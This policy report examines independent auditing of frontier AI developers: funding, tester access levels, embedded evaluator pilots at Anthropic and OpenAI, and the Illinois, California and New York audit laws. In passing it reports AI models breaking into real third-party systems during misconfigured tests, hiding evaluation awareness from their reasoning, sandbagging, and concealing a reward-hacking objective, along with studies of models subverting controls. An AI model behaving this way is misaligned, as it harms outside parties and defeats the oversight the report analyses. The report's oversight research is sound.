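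Basing the levy on revenue could raise too little from some companies to test their models. The Great American draft counts a developer as large once its revenue passes $500 million. At 0.1 per cent, a company just over that threshold would pay about $500,000, about enough to pay one researcher at METR's top salary, though its model might need as much testing as a richer rival's. The levy would therefore work better if the money went into a shared fund. Lawmakers would also have to define revenue, since Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently.

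Koivula and Tlaie instead suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they say is close to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500 share index. Capital spending rises when a company prepares to train larger models, even if it has not sold anything yet. But a developer that rents its computing power, as OpenAI does from Microsoft, usually records the rent as a running cost, so it would pay less than a rival that builds its own data centres.

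The Federation of American Scientists prefers a voluntary fee on companies. The money would fund auditors accredited by a federal clearinghouse, which would also assign them to companies. Congress might accept a voluntary fee more readily than a tax, but a developer expecting a bad report could opt out.

### Fees from compulsory audits

A law that requires audits also creates paying customers for them. Illinois passed such a law in July 2026, and a Massachusetts bill, still in conference between the two chambers in November, would go further. Irwin reports that the bill would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Unlike grants, these fees recur, so a firm that expects them can hire people on permanent contracts.

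The money again comes from the company under examination, and auditors have been known to go easy on clients who pay them. The Federation of American Scientists wants its clearinghouse to assign auditors partly for this reason. Fees also pay only for what the law requires. A compliance audit has a clear price and end point, whereas METR spent months studying the speed of Anthropic's research, which no statute required. Even with a well-designed mandate, that sort of research would probably depend on donations or public money.

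### Mandate first or auditors first

Critics of an early mandate fear that it would fill the market with weak auditors. Once the law sets a deadline, every large developer has to hire an auditor. If there are too few competent firms, weaker ones will take the work, and developers have little reason to choose the strictest. The weak firms then gain experience, clients and influence over what counts as normal practice, which makes it awkward for a regulator to disqualify them all.

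Irwin finds too few qualified people for a regime as demanding as the one in Massachusetts, and reports that training them may take longer than many realise. Frazier told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". As a rough calculation, suppose the rule covered five developers, each evaluated three times a year, and each evaluation occupied eight people for two months. Those 15 evaluations would need 20 people working full time. That is most of METR's technical staff of 25, but a country could plausibly train that many. The figure would be several times higher if each audit team had to match the developer's roles one for one, as the auditor Maurice Chiodo thinks it should.

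Supporters of a mandate reply that the auditors will not appear until someone is obliged to hire them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competitive market of licensed organisations that check AI systems against government standards. Fathom campaigns for this model and helps to fund AVERI, so it is not a neutral judge of how well the market would work. Apollo's history is some evidence for Fathom's view, since demand from developers persuaded investors to finance a larger organisation without any mandate.

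Brundage also thinks a team can have the right skills even if no single member has them all. He told Kahn that an audit team might combine people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity firm that specialises in breaking into systems, a safety non-profit and a university. AVERI's director of US policy, Nat Purser, told Irwin that continuous auditing is "a really intensive ask" but not insurmountable with a concerted effort.

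A long lead time would give firms a reason to hire and train staff before the first audit is due. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is drafting a bill with Representative Don Beyer, told Irwin that the bill would have the government do some of the testing until there are enough private verifiers.

Apollo found investors in the existing market, but METR has money and still cannot fill its posts. This suggests that a mandate would produce new firms fairly quickly but experienced researchers much more slowly. Compliance audits could therefore come first, since accounting firms can already do much of that work. Frequent evaluations of catastrophic risk need the scarcest people, so requiring these evaluations immediately would carry the greatest risk of their being done poorly.

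Licensing is supposed to keep incompetent firms out, but the licensing office itself needs staff. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing. The bill has drawn criticism for how little it provides for the office. It creates the post in a single line of its definitions, authorises no money for it, grants no special hiring powers and allows only very limited fees. The Great American draft would have given all of these to CAISI, which the bill does not mention. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the rules on licences, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an assessment.

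The sponsors can still amend the bill, and Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass in this Congress. If it passed as written, the new office would have to hire people who can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one, and its ordinary government salaries would have to compete with METR's $503,000.

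## What access outside testers get and what each level lets them find

Even a tester with enough money and good staff can answer only the questions that its access allows. Stephen Casper and colleagues gave the first full statement of this problem in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, which most audits of leading models relied on at the time, a tester can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and the activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. They argued that auditors should disclose what access they had, because finding no problems means much less if the auditor could see very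 little.

Developers have since offered several intermediate kinds of access, and experiments and accidents have given a better idea of what each one adds.

### Prompts, reasoning and fine-tuning

Testers who have only the interface that customers use can show that a model can do something or that a safeguard can fail. A jailbreak like the one UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 needs only prompts and answers. But these testers can't tell whether a model that refuses a task could do it, and they can't examine models that a company keeps for its own staff.

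Developers can remove the refusals by giving testers a version without safeguards. This is standard in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four tests that went wrong. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet. Claude then broke into third parties' real systems. The public version might have refused the task, and then nobody would have learned that the model could do this or that it would carry on against a real target. However, testers learn little from such a test about how well the safeguards work, and they can't tell from it why the model acted as it did.

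A tester who can read a model's written reasoning has some chance of distinguishing an honest failure from deliberate underperformance, which can produce the same score. In the pilot of early 2026, all four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR had already searched GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. This method works only if the reasoning includes what is driving the model's behaviour, and Transluce found that newer models no longer mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised who was asking.

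Fine-tuning, or further training, lets testers look for abilities that a model does not show when prompted. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. A tester with prompts alone would have rated these models as weak, but training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a serious limitation for frontier models because they may be able to do things that no human can demonstrate.

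A developer can let outside testers fine-tune a model through an interface without giving them the weights. The testers still cannot see how the developer originally trained the model.

### Weights and activations

White-box access makes some attacks much more efficient. With the weights, a tester can calculate how a small change to the prompt would change the answer, and use those calculations, rather than trial and error, to search for a jailbreak. With the activations, a tester can look for internal signs that a model is, for example, saying something it represents as false.

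The clearest comparison of access levels comes from an Anthropic experiment. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high ratings from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting the graders' errors, and to conceal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

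One team's failure is weak evidence that black-box methods cannot work. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and reading the data helped them, so the experiment does not isolate the value of white-box access. It still supports the broader claim in Casper's paper that auditors find more when they are not limited to a model's outputs.

Testers can't learn from a model's weights how a company uses the model, what its staff allow the model to do unsupervised, or how often its monitors miss something. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gives this as the main reason to go beyond testing models, because the risks depend on how developers use and govern them internally.

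### Documents, records and staff

An outsider who reads a company's private risk assessment can check whether the public version is a fair summary. METR first did this in October 2025, when Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

The public and private versions of a report can differ in ways that matter. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but by less than a factor of two, which gave readers little idea how close to two the estimate was. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate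 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same subject, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. It nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, supported it.

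A company's documents contain only what it knew and chose to write down, while raw records can also reveal what it missed. Anthropic found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts. In August, before the outside tester METR had read anything, Anthropic staff assembling transcripts to share with it noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious.

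Training records let a tester follow a problem as it develops. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users or OpenAI's leadership want. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists this among the joint studies that led to Apollo's present work at OpenAI. Someone testing only the finished model could find the preference but could not see that training had strengthened it.

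By interviewing employees, testers learn which records to ask for. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots." An employee may be mistaken, or may speak carefully because the employer will read the tester's report, so interviews are most useful when the tester can check them against records.

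### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He modeled this arrangement on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

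Anthropic announced the first team on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

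A company with the right to redact a report can remove much of the evidence even when it has no wish to hide the conclusion. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, which was published on 5 November. METR reported its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

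Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is a real improvement on silence. They still can't check the reasoning for themselves.

### METR's October review of misalignment risk

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, covers another part of Anthropic's August report. METR had taken on this work before the embedded arrangement began, so the reviewers had much less information. They read only Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

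Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this conclusion with several separate claims. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can keep hidden. It is very unlikely that Anthropic has failed to notice severe misalignment that affects everything a model does. If a model did try to cause serious harm, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage in most of the cases the report considers.

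METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This is less reassuring than the headline agreement suggests, because the argument from limited capability will be the first to fail as models become more capable. If limited capability is the main reason to believe that the risk is low, Anthropic will need better evidence about alignment and monitoring before it can make the same claim about later models.

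The private report also led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. METR could publish this conclusion without describing the examples. A reviewer who saw only the public report would probably have overrated the monitoring.

The two METR publications show why an arrangement shouldn't be judged by its formal terms alone. Anthropic had a veto over the October review but removed nothing, while for the November study it removed most of the best evidence. The subject matter probably explains the difference, since data on training runs and computing power would be more useful to a competitor than an opinion about monitoring.

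### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei on 12 September with his own pledge to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Apollo has placed six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected unreleased models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), training data, monitoring records and access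 to researchers.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitors. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to check the company.

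Transluce has the narrowest assignment and has published the most complete terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal evaluations for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a few models, at least one of them internal-only, and read raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, safety documentation and many past transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to give them anything more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

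| Tester and host | Subject | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access close to that of the company's own risk team | METR publishes its results; no veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion of controls, in training, tests and internal use | Two reports | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
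| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, within the agreed scope | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment evaluations | One report, with no results on internal-only models | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Some findings; most of the work is for OpenAI's staff | OpenAI may redact confidential information |

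Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

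Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the same fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's warning could therefore guide the investigation without appearing in the report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction on Transluce. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so a new danger would probably appear there first. The public will have to rely on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an independent oversight body that will receive the full findings and can hear complaints about access or redactions.

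OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication as well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company's principles for outside assessment included time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is sensible for a working jailbreak, because early publication would help attackers. But if assessors find that a model is deceptive, a delay could let the product go on sale before customers hear about the problem.

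Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, which limits what the outside testers can demand. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, so OpenAI can drop an unwelcome assessor by declining to renew. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access, but have not settled the details. Anthropic promised ongoing access, which is better but still depends on Anthropic keeping its promise. A month before the October terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had no authority over the company that Anthropic could not revoke. Anthropic has since lost its veto over reports, which answers part of this criticism, but it can still refuse to host the next assessors. Obliging it to host them would take a law, such as the bills that would require auditors or officials inside companies.

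GovAI proposes continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. The assessments would cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' permissions, and the alignment of the models. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to this proposal. OpenAI's pilots touch on monitoring and alignment but not permissions, and they run for limited periods.

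### Security and what it costs

Developers have good reasons to worry about deeper access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards. Details of training methods and computing power are valuable to competitors, and the results of biological or cyber tests could help someone planning an attack. Each additional person with access might leak something or have an account hacked.

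Outside tests can also do damage directly. In one test that OpenAI described and the security firm Irregular investigated, the fictional target's name happened to match a real internet domain. A misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, as in Anthropic's incidents. The model attacked the real website, apparently through a basic vulnerability, and used credentials it found there.

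Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal protections for deeper access, and the autumn arrangements use several of them. None requires a developer to send its weights to a tester.

**On-site work.** Testers use the company's machines in its offices, so the company's existing security applies to them. GovAI argues that embedding can therefore give outsiders deeper access under stronger controls than elsewhere. The main expense is staff, and six people at METR's advertised base salaries cost $1.5 million to $2.7 million a year. That is a large commitment for an organisation of METR's size, though OpenAI spends $2.7 million in about 17 minutes. Anthropic needed about a month to get from its pledge to the announcement that METR had started. OpenAI took 65 days to get from Altman's pledge to its agreements, and Transluce's access begins about two weeks after that at the earliest.

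**Secure rooms.** For the most sensitive material, a developer can restrict testers to a room with isolated computers and check what they take out. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, although an auditor would then have to trust the summary. Running a model in isolation takes dedicated chips. If a test needed 64 of them for six weeks, at an assumed $3 an hour each, they would cost about $194,000, which OpenAI spends in a little over a minute. Testers also work more slowly because they cannot bring in all their usual software or consult absent colleagues, and this probably matters more to them than the cost.

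**Remote queries.** The tester can send instructions to the developer's servers, where the weights stay, and receive only the results, such as the activations for a set of prompts or the answers of a fine-tuned model. The developer has to pay engineers to build and maintain the interface, but afterwards each test mainly uses computing time and needs no travel. A measurement like METR's time horizon would still take one to two weeks. Testers have to trust that the server is running the model the developer says it is, and the developer can see from the queries what the testers are looking for.

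OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee in the pilot and can screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. Vetting is inexpensive and takes perhaps a few weeks. The bigger drawback is reduced independence, because a company that can reject individuals for good reasons could also use that power to keep out a difficult critic. Testers also restrict information internally. METR has six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, which they discuss under a code name, so fewer colleagues can check that work for mistakes.

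These methods protect against theft of the weights better than they protect trade secrets or hazardous knowledge, which a report can reveal even if no file leaves the building. The usual answer is for testers to publish their conclusions and give the full evidence to a board or regulator. This works well when people agree on how to measure something. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same private evidence. Other researchers need to see that evidence to find out who is right and to develop better methods, so heavy redaction slows the science that future audits will depend on.

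## Audit duties in state law

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the assessors who now work in their offices, and either company can decline to invite others in future. But Illinois has made one kind of outside examination compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins calls this requirement a first, with "no analog in California or New York law".

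According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate adopted four floor amendments to the bill on 21 May and passed it the same day by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it six days later by 110 to 0. The votes show no sign of strong opposition from companies or trade associations. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* reports that the sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Pritzker told the Daily Herald that Congress should pass similar legislation but that many of its members were captive to special interests.

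### Which developers need an auditor

The audit duty applies only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The definition might also cover a large company outside the AI industry that fine-tunes someone else's very large model, though legislators probably did not have that in mind.

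Affiliates' revenue counts, so Google DeepMind is covered through Alphabet. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing is not covered, however capable its models are.

The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 would qualify on 1 January 2028, and its duty would begin on 31 March.

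### What the auditor examines and reports

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains most of a large developer's safety duties. The developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, its protection of unreleased weights, the risks of using models internally, and its use of outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's emergency management agency every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

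Section 15 requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and Section 20 protects whistleblowers. The auditor has no express duty to check compliance with either section, but will probably see some of the incident work because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

Auditors do not need a licence. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though these hardly exist yet for frontier AI. They must also have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define a financial interest. A shareholding clearly counts, but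 it is less clear whether a valuable consulting contract does.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act gives the auditor access to documents and records, but no explicit right to query a model, fine-tune it or examine its weights. An auditor who doubted a test result would therefore have no clear right to repeat the test.

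The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviation and the reason for it, and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power. This assessment leaves the most room for judgement, and a good auditor could make it very useful. The report also lists the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

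### A developer's first audit year

Lakeshore, an imaginary private company in Chicago, has trained a model above the threshold and had revenue of $2 billion in 2026. It already counts as large when the Act takes effect.

On 1 January 2027 Lakeshore must have a disclosure statement on file with the emergency management agency, naming its contacts and everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company. Failing to file costs up to $1,000 a day. Lakeshore also pays a "pro rata share" of the agency's cost of administering the Act. The Act gives no formula, but if the agency expected to spend $3 million and divided it equally among six developers, each would owe $500,000. During 2027 Lakeshore publishes transparency reports and submits summaries on internal use, but nobody has to audit them.

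The framework duty and the audit duty both begin on 1 January 2028. On 1 February, Lakeshore hires an accounting firm that has two frontier safety specialists under contract. The auditors spend the spring in Lakeshore's offices, reading test records.

On 15 May Lakeshore releases a new model. Its transparency report must state how far outside evaluators took part in the risk assessments, and the auditors can check this against the records. On 10 June Lakeshore drops a biological test from its framework. It has until 10 July to publish the new version and a justification, and after the change the auditors can no longer fault it for leaving out the test.

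The auditors deliver their report on 1 September. They have found that in April, when the old framework still applied, staff began using a model internally without running that biological test. Lakeshore then has 30 days, until 1 October, to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General may sue over the missed test, because Lakeshore's failure to follow its own framework is a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

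Lakeshore keeps the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. If it withdraws the model on 30 June 2031, it can destroy the report on 30 June 2036.

Lakeshore and its auditors chose the dates in February, May, June and September. The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor annually but sets no date for finishing the audit. A slower company could hire its auditor in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029, so the public may see few reports before then.

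### Gaps in the Illinois audit

Lakeshore violated its framework in April but was free to weaken it in June. The Act specifies which subjects a framework must cover and leaves nearly all the substance to the developer. Having to publish the framework and justify each material change puts some pressure on a developer that sets itself easy tests. How much a clean compliance audit indicates about safety is a separate question, and older audit laws offer better evidence on it than the Illinois text does.

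Redaction is a more serious problem, because the state gets the same kind of edited report as the public. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The developer must give the Attorney General the report on request "with redactions", and no state body has an explicit right to the full text.

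The legislators seem to have expected that the state might obtain an unredacted audit report anyway, because the Act exempts any such report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. The Attorney General could perhaps get one through a lawsuit, but the evidence that would justify suing may be redacted. If an Illinois auditor learned from private documents that a developer's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, as METR did at Anthropic, the developer would be the first to decide how much of that finding officials could read.

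The fines are small for the biggest companies. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI spends $1 million in a little over six minutes and $3 million in about 19. Even for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the Act.

An audit could still change a developer's behaviour more than one would expect from the fines. A company will struggle to argue that it spoke in good faith if it repeats a claim that its own auditor has contradicted in a signed report. Customers and insurers will also be able to read at least part of each report.

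The Act also lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law instead. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits that are at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois and that cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its reporting of incidents. The Act does not explicitly require its own audits to cover as much.

### California and New York require disclosure

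According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and of New York's amended RAISE Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classifies all three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

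SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When the developer releases a model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part. New York's amended law has similar requirements. A developer can satisfy both laws by truthfully reporting that outsiders played a very small part. Neither law sets a minimum length or level of access for outside tests, so a developer can report even a very short test as third-party evaluation.

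Disclosure has some use. It lets readers compare companies, and a developer that falsely claims outside testing in its transparency report takes a legal risk, but no independent party has to check the claim.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. It would have preferred a federal law, but argued that powerful AI would advance whether or not there was "consensus in Washington". OpenAI pressed for national rules, arguing that separate state laws cause friction and duplication. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill, objecting in part that it singled out large developers when smaller ones might also build dangerous models. The bill's official sponsors were Economic Security California Action and two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025).

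### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

California's legislature had already passed an audit duty in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The Illinois clause closely resembles the bill as described in the California Legislature's digest, including the requirement to keep the unredacted report for five years after the model is withdrawn. SB 1047 was stronger on one point, because developers would have had to show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request.

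The fight over SB 1047 was mostly about provisions such as liability for catastrophic harm and a duty to be able to shut a model down, rather than audits. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that frontier safety was a federal matter. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Safety groups, including Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, sponsored the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of frontier companies, who warned of risks including human extinction.

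Newsom vetoed the bill, including its audit clause, in September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended third-party assessments. In July 2025, the audit requirement returned as an amendment to SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the amended bill 9–0 over renewed objections from technology companies. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that developers would define and publish their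 own protocols "and then they will have to follow them".

The bill lost its audit requirement over the summer. The same legislative analysis that names the sponsors lists the main duties in the 5 September version, which are frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing, but not audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. That explanation is plausible, though a duty that would not have begun for more than four years was also easy to give up.

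New York's RAISE Act, as Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in 2025, required an annual independent audit. Accounts of the later versions conflict, but the requirement seems to have been removed before the legislature passed the bill that June, and therefore before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to it. The amended law does not require an audit.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had worried that the New York bill was too broad. When Hochul signed a softened version in December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support and again called for a federal law. Others in the industry remained hostile. A political committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, campaigned against Bores and argued that state laws would create a patchwork of different rules.

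The three start dates reflect different guesses about how fast the auditing profession can grow. SB 1047 would have allowed about 15 months between the governor's decision and the first audit duty, and the SB 53 amendment would have allowed more than four years. Illinois allows almost 18 months.

### The ASSURE Act

In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 53 still does not require developers to hire any of them. In October, Johnson (2026) reported that California wanted audits to be mandatory and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls, in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

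On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would go well beyond the audit her committee had proposed in 2025. The state would assign evaluators to work inside each large developer. It could also order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release.

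The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) starts its case for the bill with an incident during testing in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The document argues that it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. Much of what the public knows about these incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

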